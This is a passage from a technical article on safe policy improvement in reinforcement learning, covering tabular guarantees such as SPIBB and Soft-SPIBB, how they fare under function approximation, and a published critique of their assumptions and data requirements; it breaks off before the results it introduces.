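# Tabular safety guarantees in reinforcement learning and what survives of them under function approximation

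## What a tabular safety guarantee says, and what function approximation changes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The goal of learning is to find a policy, or rule for picking actions, that collects a lot of reward.

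Trial and error is harder to justify in farming or medicine than in a simulator. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that years can pass before anyone can judge the outcome of a treatment, and a bad update stays in force all that time. Researchers have therefore developed algorithms with proofs of safety. Some proofs show that the new policy is no worse than the current one, up to a small margin, while others concern performance in the worst of a set of possible environments.

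Most of these proofs are tabular, meaning they assume finitely many states and a separate stored number for every state or state-action pair. Real systems rarely meet these assumptions. When states are camera images, for example, no table can have a row for every one, so engineers compute values and action probabilities with a neural network instead. This is function approximation, and its defining feature is that changing the value of one state changes the values of others. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes existing improvement guarantees as largely confined to tables and to learning from a fixed dataset, and as dependent on exhaustive coverage of states and actions.

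### A robot and a bridge

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each next state, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot has two states, a depot and a far district. It starts at the depot, where it can stay and serve local orders for a reward of 1 per step, or cross a bridge to the far district for a reward of 0. Once there, it never returns, and at each step it can serve orders for a reward of 2 or idle for a reward of 0. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay.

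The return $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted sum of rewards, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t]$. Suppose the existing policy stays at the depot forever. Its return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A policy must specify what to do in every state, including those it never reaches, so suppose this one also chooses "serve" in the far district.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. Here $V^\pi$ is 10 at the depot and 20 in the far district. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much that one deviation from $\pi$ gains or loses.

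| State | Action | Reward | Next state | $Q^\pi$ | $A^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot | stay | 1 | depot | 10 | 0 |
| depot | cross | 0 | far district | 18 | +8 |
| far district | serve | 2 | far district | 20 | 0 |
| far district | idle | 0 | far district | 18 | −2 |

The last definition is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

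The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. The existing policy has occupancy 1 at the depot and 0 across the bridge. Any policy that crosses at once has occupancy 0.1 at the depot and 0.9 in the far district.

### The two guarantees

Safe policy improvement (SPI) compares a new policy with a baseline policy $\pi_b$, which is the policy already in use and usually also the one that collected the data. An algorithm takes a dataset $D$ and returns a policy $\hat\pi_D$. It satisfies SPI with margin $\zeta$ and confidence $1-\delta$ if

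$$\Pr\big[\,J(\hat\pi_D) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability in the guarantee can be read in two ways. In the frequentist reading, the environment is fixed and the dataset varies. If a hundred teams each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$, we should expect up to five of them to get a policy more than $\zeta$ below the baseline, with no sign that this had happened. Laroche and colleagues start from the Bayesian reading, in which the dataset is fixed and the probability is over the environments that remain plausible after seeing it. The probability is not over single runs of the finished policy in either reading. $J$ is already an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy the inequality and still have an occasional terrible run.

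The margin matters as much as the confidence. No reward in the robot problem is negative and the baseline earns 10, so an SPI guarantee with $\zeta = 10$ is vacuous, meaning that it holds for every policy, including one that crosses the bridge and idles forever. Margins also add up across updates, so after $k$ successive updates, each safe relative to the previous policy, we can conclude in general only that the total loss is at most $k\zeta$ with probability at least $1-k\delta$.

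The robust guarantee needs no baseline. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets as all plausible transition probabilities, for example all those consistent with a historical dataset. The robust return of a policy, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, is its worst-case expected return over that set, and the goal is

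$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P).$$

No probability appears in this expression. The guarantee covers every model in $\mathcal{P}$ and no model outside it, so everything depends on whether the true environment is inside. Suppose the bridge is unreliable: an attempt to cross succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the robot at the depot with nothing. Crossing and then serving has return $18p/(0.1+0.9p)$. If the designer knows only that $p$ is at least 0.2, the worst case is about 12.9 and the robust policy crosses. If the set extends down to $p = 0.1$, the worst case is about 9.5 and the robust policy stays home with its certain 10. (Algorithms that solve such problems efficiently usually add an assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst case splits up state by state.)

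Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) connect the two guarantees in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. They call a policy safe if its true return is no worse than the baseline's, and they look for a policy that beats the baseline in every model in an uncertainty set. If the set contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$, such a policy satisfies SPI at that confidence.

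This objective still differs from maximising worst-case return, as a small example from Petrik and colleagues shows. The baseline earns 2 in one possible environment and 1 in the other. One alternative action earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 in both. Maximising worst-case return means choosing the second action, which does not improve on the baseline in the first environment. A fair coin flip between the two actions earns 2.5 and 1.5, which beats the baseline by 0.5 in both environments but has a lower worst-case return than the second action. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that solves every instance. The difficulty disappears when the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then a constant. This is true in the robot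 example, where staying earns 10 regardless of the bridge.

In these guarantees, "safe" means "has enough expected return". Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an overloaded term. They address uncertainty about the model's parameters, but the term can also refer to randomness within a known environment, people's ability to interrupt the agent, or exploration in a hazardous place. If the reward function doesn't account for damage to the bridge, a policy can satisfy both guarantees even if it makes the robot destroy the bridge. And if the baseline was already harmful, the new policy can be equally harmful and still satisfy SPI.

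### The difference between two policies

Nearly every improvement proof uses the same identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002) prove in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It expresses the difference in return between a new policy $\pi'$ and an old policy $\pi$ in terms of the advantages of $\pi$.

Run $\pi'$ and look at step $t$. By the definition of the advantage, the expected value of $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps. The rewards add up to $J(\pi')$. The value terms cancel in pairs, since each $\gamma^{t+1}V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. Only $-V^\pi(s_0)$ survives, and its expectation is $-J(\pi)$. (*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets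 out this cancellation for a finite number of steps, where one last term remains that vanishes as the number grows.) Collecting the discounted visits into an occupancy measure gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The advantages belong to the old policy, about which there are data. The occupancy $d^{\pi'}$ belongs to the new policy, which nobody has run.

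In the robot example, suppose two candidate policies both cross the bridge, and then one serves while the other idles. For the one that serves, the identity gives $(0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 0)/0.1 = 8$, which matches the rise in return from 10 to 18. For the one that idles, it gives $(0.1 \times 8 - 0.9 \times 2)/0.1 = -10$, which matches the fall from 10 to 0. Replacing the new occupancy with the old one gives both candidates the same predicted gain, $8/0.1 = 80$, because the old policy spends all its time at the depot, where both candidates do the same thing. But no policy earns more than 18 from the depot, and the idling candidate actually loses the baseline's entire return.

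Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. It is just as bad in a table whose rows for the far district are empty. But empty rows in a table are easy to identify, so a proof can require that there be none, or that the policy follow the baseline there. A network returns a number for the far district with no indication of whether any data came from it.

### Why values converge in a table

The identity presupposes values, and algorithms compute values by repetition. Start with any guess $f$, and replace it everywhere with the immediate reward plus the discounted guess at the next state:

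$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{a'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,f(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman operator for $\pi$. The true $Q^\pi$ is the one function that it leaves unchanged.

Apply the operator to two different guesses $f$ and $g$. The rewards are the same and cancel in the difference. What remains is $\gamma$ times an average of $f-g$ over next states and actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest entry. So the largest disagreement between the guesses shrinks by at least a factor $\gamma$:

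$$\|\mathcal{T}^\pi f - \mathcal{T}^\pi g\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|f-g\|_\infty.$$

An operator with this property is a contraction. If we set $g = Q^\pi$ and apply the operator $n$ times, the error is at most $\gamma^n$ times the initial error, as shown in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025). The operator that uses the best next action instead of the policy's own is also a contraction. For the robot's baseline, a guess of 0 at the depot becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and after 44 rounds it is within 0.1 of the true value of 10.

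The argument relies on the algorithm computing the right-hand side for every state and then storing each result exactly in its own row of the table. With function approximation, the algorithm cannot store the results exactly. It has to find the parameters that produce the closest values, and this additional step has its own effect on the error.

### Two states and one weight

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a minimal example in which the fitting step can make the value estimates diverge. In terms of the robot, the policy is fixed to cross the bridge, every crossing succeeds, and all rewards are zero. The first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and both have a true value of 0. The values are represented with a single weight $w$. The first state has feature 1 and value $w$, and the second has feature 2 and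 value $2w$. Setting $w = 0$ gives the true values exactly, so the representation is adequate.

If we start from some $w \neq 0$ and update only the first state, its target is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$, so the new weight is $2\gamma w$. Each further update multiplies the weight by $2\gamma$ again, so it grows in magnitude without bound if $2\gamma > 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 1.8, and ten updates turn an error of 1 into an error of 357. Smaller steps only slow the divergence. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method that moves a value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its target, gives $w \leftarrow w\,[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)]$, which diverges under the same condition. *TD Convergence* (2023) revisits the example and attributes the divergence to the shared feature, because any change to the first state's value also changes the value of the state that supplies its target.

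The condition depends on which states the algorithm updates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy fit both states at once by least squares, minimising $(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2$ over the new weight $w'$. The solution is $w' = \tfrac{6}{5}\gamma w$, so the weight diverges when $\gamma > 5/6$. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest value from $2|w|$ to $2\gamma|w|$, exactly as in a table, but the least-squares fit then multiplies it by 6/5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest value therefore grows by 8% per round.

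If the two states are instead weighted by the occupancy of the policy under evaluation ($1-\gamma$ for the first and $\gamma$ for the second), the same calculation gives a multiplier of $2\gamma(1+\gamma)/(1+3\gamma)$, which is below 1 for every $\gamma < 1$. So the error shrinks when the data match the state frequencies of that policy, but it can grow when they come from a different distribution, as they do when an algorithm learns a new policy from a baseline's data.

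The example also separates two assumptions that recur throughout the theory. Realizability requires the function class to contain the value function being sought, which it does here. Bellman completeness requires that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class give another function in the class. This fails here because the operator turns $(w, 2w)$ into $(2\gamma w, 2\gamma w)$, which no single weight can represent unless $w = 0$. Jiang and Xie warn that realizability, which suffices in ordinary supervised learning, is often not enough in reinforcement learning. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness. In the two-state problem, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, but enlarging it to all multiples of $(1,2)$ makes it incomplete.

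Fitting can also converge to values that are somewhat wrong. Kakade and Langford cite a standard bound for a policy that acts greedily on approximate values, under which its value at any state falls below the old policy's by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at any state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 9, nearly all of what the robot's baseline earns. Moreover, $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states, whereas fitting a network to data reduces an average error over the states in the data.

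### What the tabular proofs take for granted

Six assumptions carry most of the weight.

- The states are finite in number. Sometimes this is mere convenience. Jiang and Xie observe that a finite-sample guarantee without any dependence on the number of states extends to continuous ones almost as a formality. In other proofs the number of states sits inside the bound, and there it matters a great deal.
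- Visits are countable. The usual SPI theorem requires a minimum number of visits to each state and action, and a camera may never produce the same image twice.
- Somebody can maximise over policies exactly. The first theorem in Delgrange and colleagues, for instance, assumes finite states and actions and defines each new policy as the exact best one within a neighbourhood of the last. Gradient descent on a network gives no such assurance. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* list the shortfall as a separate optimisation error, on top of the statistical error from limited data.
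- The baseline is known. Laroche and colleagues need its action probabilities, while other SPI methods need only its performance. Logs of human decisions contain no action probabilities.
- Occupancies are accurate, including that of the policy nobody has run.
- The contraction survives approximation. With one weight and two states it already may not.

### Four fates of a proof

When a neural network replaces the table, one of four things can happen to a step of a proof, and the outcome may differ between steps of the same algorithm.

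A tabular result can carry over unchanged. For example, the derivation of the performance difference identity doesn't depend on how a computer stores the policies. Importance sampling also carries over. It estimates a new policy's return from old trajectories, weighting each trajectory by the product of its importance ratios (the probability of each action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old). Jiang and Xie's guarantee for a fixed policy has no term for the number of states, and it applies to both networks and tables.

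A tabular guarantee can carry over to function approximation under new assumptions that replace what the table provided. For learning from a fixed dataset, Che lists Bellman completeness together with data that cover every policy as sufficient for learning from a reasonable amount of data. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish that a particular network satisfies completeness on a particular task. Using a larger network, the usual remedy for a bad fit, can take it further from completeness.

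The proof for importance sampling carries over to function approximation, but its bound can become vacuous. If no per-step importance ratio exceeds 2 and an episode lasts 50 steps, the number of trajectories the guarantee requires scales with $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. Tabular bounds can be vacuous too. Laroche and colleagues remark that in all their experiments, the model-error term in an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues would equal 2, the maximum for this kind of distance between distributions. With the discount factor of 0.95 in those experiments, the theorem then permits a loss of 1,520 times the maximum reward, although the expected returns of two policies can differ by at most 40 times the maximum reward.

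In other cases, the method keeps only the motivation of the tabular theory. Laroche and colleagues also built a deep version of their tabular algorithm, SPIBB-DQN, on top of DQN, a widely used method that trains a network to predict action values. It replaces the tabular algorithm's real visit counts with pseudo-counts, which estimate how often something similar has occurred. Their theorem that the modified training targets reproduce the tabular solution applies only to finite MDPs, and for the network they report measurements on a navigation task. Much of deep robust learning also keeps only the motivation. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same max-min objective as the tabular theory and describes the aim of robust reinforcement learning as approximating the policy that solves it. Without a bound on the gap, how close an approximation comes has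 to be tested by experiment.

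## Visit counts and the proof that a new policy is no worse than the old

The most direct way to improve on a baseline policy using a fixed dataset is to estimate a transition table from the data and plan with it. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. The estimated probability $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the fraction of those visits that led to state $s'$. A planner then computes the best policy for $\hat P$ as if it were the true table $P$. A proof of safety has to show that, with large enough counts, a policy that beats the baseline in $\hat P$ can't be much worse than the baseline in $P$.

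### How wrong one row can be

Take a single state-action pair and its row of the table, which lists the probabilities of all next states. The usual measure of error is the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. It lies between 0 and 2. Petrik and colleagues start from an inequality of Weissman and others, which bounds the chance of a large error after $N$ visits when there are $|\mathcal X|$ states:

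$$\Pr\big[\|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1 \ge \epsilon\big] \le (2^{|\mathcal X|}-2)\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The factor $2^{|\mathcal X|}$ comes from counting sets of states. The $\ell_1$ distance is twice the largest error in $\hat P$'s estimate of the probability of landing in any set of next states. For one fixed set, the estimate is a frequency, like the share of heads in $N$ coin tosses, and by Hoeffding's inequality it is too high by at least $\epsilon/2$ with probability at most $e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$. The estimate is always exact for the empty set and the set of all states, so adding up the failure probabilities for the other $2^{|\mathcal X|}-2$ sets gives the bound.

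All rows have to be accurate at once, so the next step is a union bound. If each of the $|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|$ rows fails with probability at most $\delta/(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|)$, then the probability that any row fails is at most $\delta$, however the failures are correlated. Solving for the error gives

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal X|}}{\delta}}.$$

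Higher confidence requires few extra visits here, because $\delta$ sits inside a logarithm. The visits needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of states, because the logarithm of $2^{|\mathcal X|}$ is $|\mathcal X|\log 2$, so no number of visits is enough when there are infinitely many states.

### From rows to returns

Now suppose every row is within $e$ of the truth, and evaluate one policy in both tables. Write $V$ for its values under $P$ and $\hat V$ for its values under $\hat P$. If the rewards are known they cancel, and

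$$V-\hat V=\gamma P(V-\hat V)+\gamma(P-\hat P)\hat V,$$

where $P$ and $\hat P$ stand for the transitions under that policy. The first term on the right is the same discrepancy one step later. The second is fresh error, and it is at most $\gamma e V_{\max}$ in any state, where $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the absolute value of any return. Unrolling the equation adds up one fresh error per step, each discounted, so the policy's returns in the two tables differ by at most

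$$\Delta=\frac{\gamma\, e\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The rest is a chain of three inequalities. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for $\hat P$. Its true return is at least its estimated return minus $\Delta$. Its estimated return is at least the baseline's, since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in that table, and the baseline's estimated return is at least its true return minus $\Delta$. So

$$J(\hat\pi,P)\ \ge\ J(\pi_b,P)-2\Delta.$$

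Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound with the truly optimal policy in place of the baseline. Laroche and colleagues turn it round to ask how many visits give a chosen margin $\zeta$. They also estimate the rewards, and their formula has an extra 2 inside the logarithm. If we write $L=\log(2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal X|}/\delta)$ for that logarithm, the requirement is

$$N(s,a)\ \ge\ 8\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}\right)^{2} L\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

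If the delivery robot's baseline policy never crosses the bridge, the visit count for crossing is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, however much data there is about the depot.

One could instead keep the uneven errors and accept a new policy only if its most pessimistic return beats the baseline's most optimistic one. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a policy that is better in every case. In their example, both policies pass through the same uncertain state. If that state turns out well, the new policy earns 11 and the baseline earns 10. If it turns out badly, they earn −9 and −10. The test rejects the new policy because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10.

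Minimising the worst-case shortfall directly avoids this, but that is the NP-hard problem from the previous section. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the baseline's own transitions as known exactly. They tested it on a battery that buys and sells electricity. The physics of charging is well understood, so the only uncertain transitions are those between ten price levels, rather than those of a thousand state-action pairs. Averaged over five runs, the approximation did best in most cases. Laroche and colleagues object that it has no formal proof. They also point out that if the baseline takes every action with nonzero probability in every state, the approximation treats the whole transition table as exact, and the method becomes ordinary planning in $\hat P$.

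### Copying the baseline where the data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), restricts where the policy may change instead of requiring enough visits to every state-action pair. If a pair's visit count is below a chosen threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the best of the well-sampled actions.

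Their worked example has four actions in one state. The last column shows a looser variant, which can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but cannot raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough visits? | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

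SPIBB doesn't raise the probability of action 4, which looks best, or lower that of action 1, which looks worst, because the value estimates for both rest on too little data.

When the robot's baseline never crosses the bridge, SPIBB copies its zero probability of crossing and stays at the depot. It gives up the possible return of 18 and cannot cross the bridge and idle there. If the baseline crossed once in a thousand steps at the depot, SPIBB would need data from about $1000\,N_\wedge$ of those steps before it could make crossing its policy.

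The copied actions still have badly estimated rows, and the new policy still passes through them, so the earlier argument doesn't apply as it stands. Laroche and colleagues get round this by merging steps. Between one free decision and the next, every policy that SPIBB may choose behaves exactly like the baseline. A well-sampled action, together with any copied steps that follow it, can therefore count as one long action. The baseline generated the data, so the data contain enough examples of where each long action ends up, even if some steps inside it are rare. The concentration bound then holds for the long actions, and the error carries over to the return as before. With the same logarithm $L$, the margin is

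$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}\;-\;\big[J(\hat\pi,\hat P)-J(\pi_b,\hat P)\big].$$

(The proof in the appendix has the logarithm under the root, as here. The statement in the main text prints it outside.) The bracket is the improvement predicted by the estimated table. It is unknown until the algorithm has run, so anyone planning ahead sets it to zero and solves for the threshold:

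$$N_\wedge=32\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}\right)^{2} L.$$

This is four times the earlier requirement because of a factor of 2 in the analysis of the long actions. Laroche and colleagues suspect this factor is unnecessary but have not been able to remove it.

The looser variant has no such theorem. An action may look bad only because of two unlucky samples, and a policy that drops it can get a lower return.

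### What the experiments used

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid with four moves. The agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time and backwards 5% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The baseline scores 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. They repeated the procedure 100,000 times, with a fresh dataset each time, and reported the mean performance and the 1%-CVaR, the mean performance over the worst 1% of runs.

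Plain planning in $\hat P$ improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very bad, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them, and one lucky example is enough to mislead the planner. Maximising the worst-case return did worse still, producing policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving towards the goal. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs, except for a slight drop below it with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. The looser variant was safer than SPIBB here, although the proof covers only SPIBB.

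The second test used randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each state-action pair. When the baseline was poor, every method improved on it easily, and plain planning was among the safest. When the baseline was already close to optimal, only the two SPIBB algorithms were even approximately safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues write that a loss of half the gap between the baseline and the optimum is "actually predicted by the theory", since the theorem allows a margin $\zeta$.

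That gives the theory too much credit. These runs used $N_\wedge=10$. With 50 states, $\gamma=0.95$, $V_{\max}=1$ and 95% confidence, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 236 in a problem where no policy can earn more than 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible loss. On the grid, even the more cautious setting of $N_\wedge=20$ gives about 128, although the most that can be lost relative to the baseline is 0.4. The experiments are good evidence that copying the baseline on rare actions prevents disasters in small problems, but the numerical guarantee is too loose to explain their results.

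Laroche and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on an assumption of the proof. They collected the grid data with a uniformly random policy instead of the baseline, so the data no longer matched the long actions. Both SPIBB algorithms still beat the alternatives, but they were not completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

### Two million visits on a small river

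Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, calculated how much data the guarantee would require in practice. They used the Wet Chicken benchmark, in which a boater tries to stay as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. A boater who goes over starts again upstream. The river has 25 positions, and the boater has five actions: drift, paddle back at half or full strength, and move left or right. Rewards rise towards the waterfall, up to 4 per step, and with $\gamma=0.95$ the returns lie between 0 and 80. The optimal policy has a return of 43.1, a uniformly random policy 20.7, and the baseline in this test 29.5.

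They set $V_{\max}=20$, after centring the scale at zero, and asked for $\zeta=8$ at $\delta=0.05$. The factor in front of $L$ is $32\times 400/(64\times 0.0025)=80{,}000$. The logarithm $L$ itself is

$$\log\frac{2\times 25\times 5\times 2^{25}}{0.05}\approx 25.85,$$

so $N_\wedge\approx 2{,}067{,}670$ visits for each pair whose action the policy may freely change. Two thirds of the logarithm comes from $2^{25}$.

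Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114 instead. The formula gives that number for $\delta=0.95$, so they seem to have used the confidence level in place of the failure probability. Their printed formula also omits the square on $V_{\max}$, but they must have included it in the calculation, because without it the result would be only 103,383. Neither slip affects their conclusion that SPIBB would return the baseline unless there were far more than ten million observations. If anything, they understate the problem. Their baseline takes its preferred action except for a 20% chance of choosing uniformly among the five actions, so it takes each other action 4% of the time. Collecting about two million examples of one of those actions at a single position on the river would require about 52 million visits to that position.

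Even with all this data, the margin would be wide. Subtracting 8 from 29.5 leaves 21.5, which is barely better than paddling at random. Halving the margin to 4 would quadruple the requirement to more than eight million visits per pair. Increasing the confidence requires much less additional data, with a change from $\delta=0.05$ to $\delta=0.001$ adding about 15%.

Scholl and colleagues used $N_\wedge=7$ on Wet Chicken and $N_\wedge=10$ on the random MDPs in their performance experiments. They say that they chose these settings for performance, without regard to the guarantees. The theorem requires a threshold about 295,000 times larger than 7, and the $\zeta$ corresponding to 7 is about 4,350 on a scale of 80. The proof is uninformative from its first step, because after seven visits the bound on the error of a row is 2.7, and no two rows can differ by more than 2. The bound rules nothing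 out until there have been 13 visits.

### The proof that failed

A threshold makes an abrupt cut. SPIBB freezes an action just below it and lets the policy change completely just above it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cut with a budget. Their Soft-SPIBB algorithms may change the policy anywhere, as long as the changes in each state, weighted by the uncertainty of the actions involved, stay within $\epsilon$:

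$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon .$$

The abstract describes the method as "provably-safe". Two theorems stand behind the phrase. One covers policies that stay within the budget and also choose actions that are, on average, at least as good as the baseline's in every state, judged by the baseline's action values in the estimated model. The algorithms meet that extra condition if they stop after a single round of policy improvement. Normally they run until convergence, and then they depend on the other theorem, which replaces the condition with an assumption about how uncertainty is spread. For some constant $\kappa<1/\gamma$, and for every state and action,

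$$\sum_{s',a'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,e(s',a')\ \le\ \kappa\, e(s,a).$$

This condition means that the average uncertainty one step ahead is at most $\kappa$ times the uncertainty at the current pair. The proof uses it because the error in a pair's value includes the discounted error of the pairs that follow. If uncertainty grows by a factor of at most $\kappa$ per step, a geometric series with ratio $\kappa\gamma$ bounds the total error, and its sum is finite as long as $\kappa\gamma < 1$.

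Scholl and colleagues found a very small environment that violates the assumption. Its one starting state has one action, which leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. The uncertainty $e$ is proportional to one over the square root of the visit count, and each visit to the start adds a visit to only one final state. Suppose $n=2$ and the data contain 100 visits to the start and 50 to each final state. The uncertainty of each final state is then $\sqrt{100/50}\approx 1.41$ times that of the start, but with $\gamma=0.95$ the assumption allows a ratio below 1.053. A million visits split evenly would give the same ratio, and an uneven split would raise the average ratio. In general the average ratio is at least $\sqrt n$, so for every discount factor there is an $n$ for which the environment violates the assumption on any dataset that contains every state-action pair at least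 once.

Forks are not unusual, and Scholl and colleagues also looked for the problem in the random MDPs from Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, which used a discount factor of 0.95. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at every state-action pair.

Scholl and colleagues name two works that had by then repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe: *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), by Simão and two of the three Soft-SPIBB authors, and Leurent's 2020 doctoral thesis on autonomous driving. A reader who checked only the theorem's statement would have found nothing wrong, because the theorem does follow from its assumption.

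It would have been worth putting numbers into the conclusion, though. One of the losses it allows is

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\kappa\gamma)}\,\epsilon V_{\max},$$

which at $\gamma=0.95$ is at least $780\,\epsilon V_{\max}$, even if $\kappa$ is close to zero. The random-MDP experiments used $\epsilon=2$ in problems whose largest possible return is 1. So the guarantee would have been vacuous there even if the assumption had been true.

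### The repair and its price

Scholl and colleagues went back to the first theorem and changed the algorithm to meet its condition. That theorem needed a repair of its own. It applied Hoeffding's inequality to the baseline's action values as computed in the estimated model, but the inequality is about averages of independent samples, and those values are not such averages. The corrected version uses a plain average instead. For each pair, it takes the returns that actually followed each visit in the data and averages them to get $\hat Q(s,a)$. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds the constraint that in every state

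$$\sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\ \ge\ \sum_a \hat Q(s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s).$$

The proof is short and runs through the performance difference identity. The difference in return is a sum, over the states the new policy visits, of the baseline's true action values times the change in action probabilities. Split each true value into the estimate $\hat Q$ and its error. The part with $\hat Q$ can't be negative, because of the new constraint. The part with the error is at most $\epsilon G_{\max}$ per step, because of the budget, where $G_{\max}$ limits the absolute value of any observed return. Adding up the discounted steps gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a loss of no more than

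$$\frac{\epsilon\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term $2^{|\mathcal X|}$ disappears because the algorithm estimates only one number for each state-action pair, the baseline's value, whereas SPIBB's proof requires estimates of all the next-state probabilities. The uncertainty is now $\sqrt{(2/N)\log(2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|/\delta)}$, which depends on the number of states only through a logarithm.

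Changing the policy still takes a lot of data. On Wet Chicken, with $G_{\max}=40$, a margin of 8 requires $\epsilon=0.01$. If two actions each have 10,000 visits, the algorithm can shift about 12 percentage points of probability from one to the other within its budget at $\delta=0.05$. Shifting all the probability would take about 680,000 visits to each. The theorem also requires the returns for each state-action pair to be independent. This isn't automatic on Wet Chicken, which has no episodes, because returns measured from nearby steps of one long trajectory share most of their rewards.

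Scholl and colleagues then chose settings that make the bounds meaningful and compared them with the algorithms' actual performance. They ran the corrected algorithm in two forms, one with Hoeffding's inequality and one with an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that gives a tighter bound when the returns have low variance. They also included DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action value and penalises uncertain actions. The baseline earns 29.5, and each performance figure is the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs.

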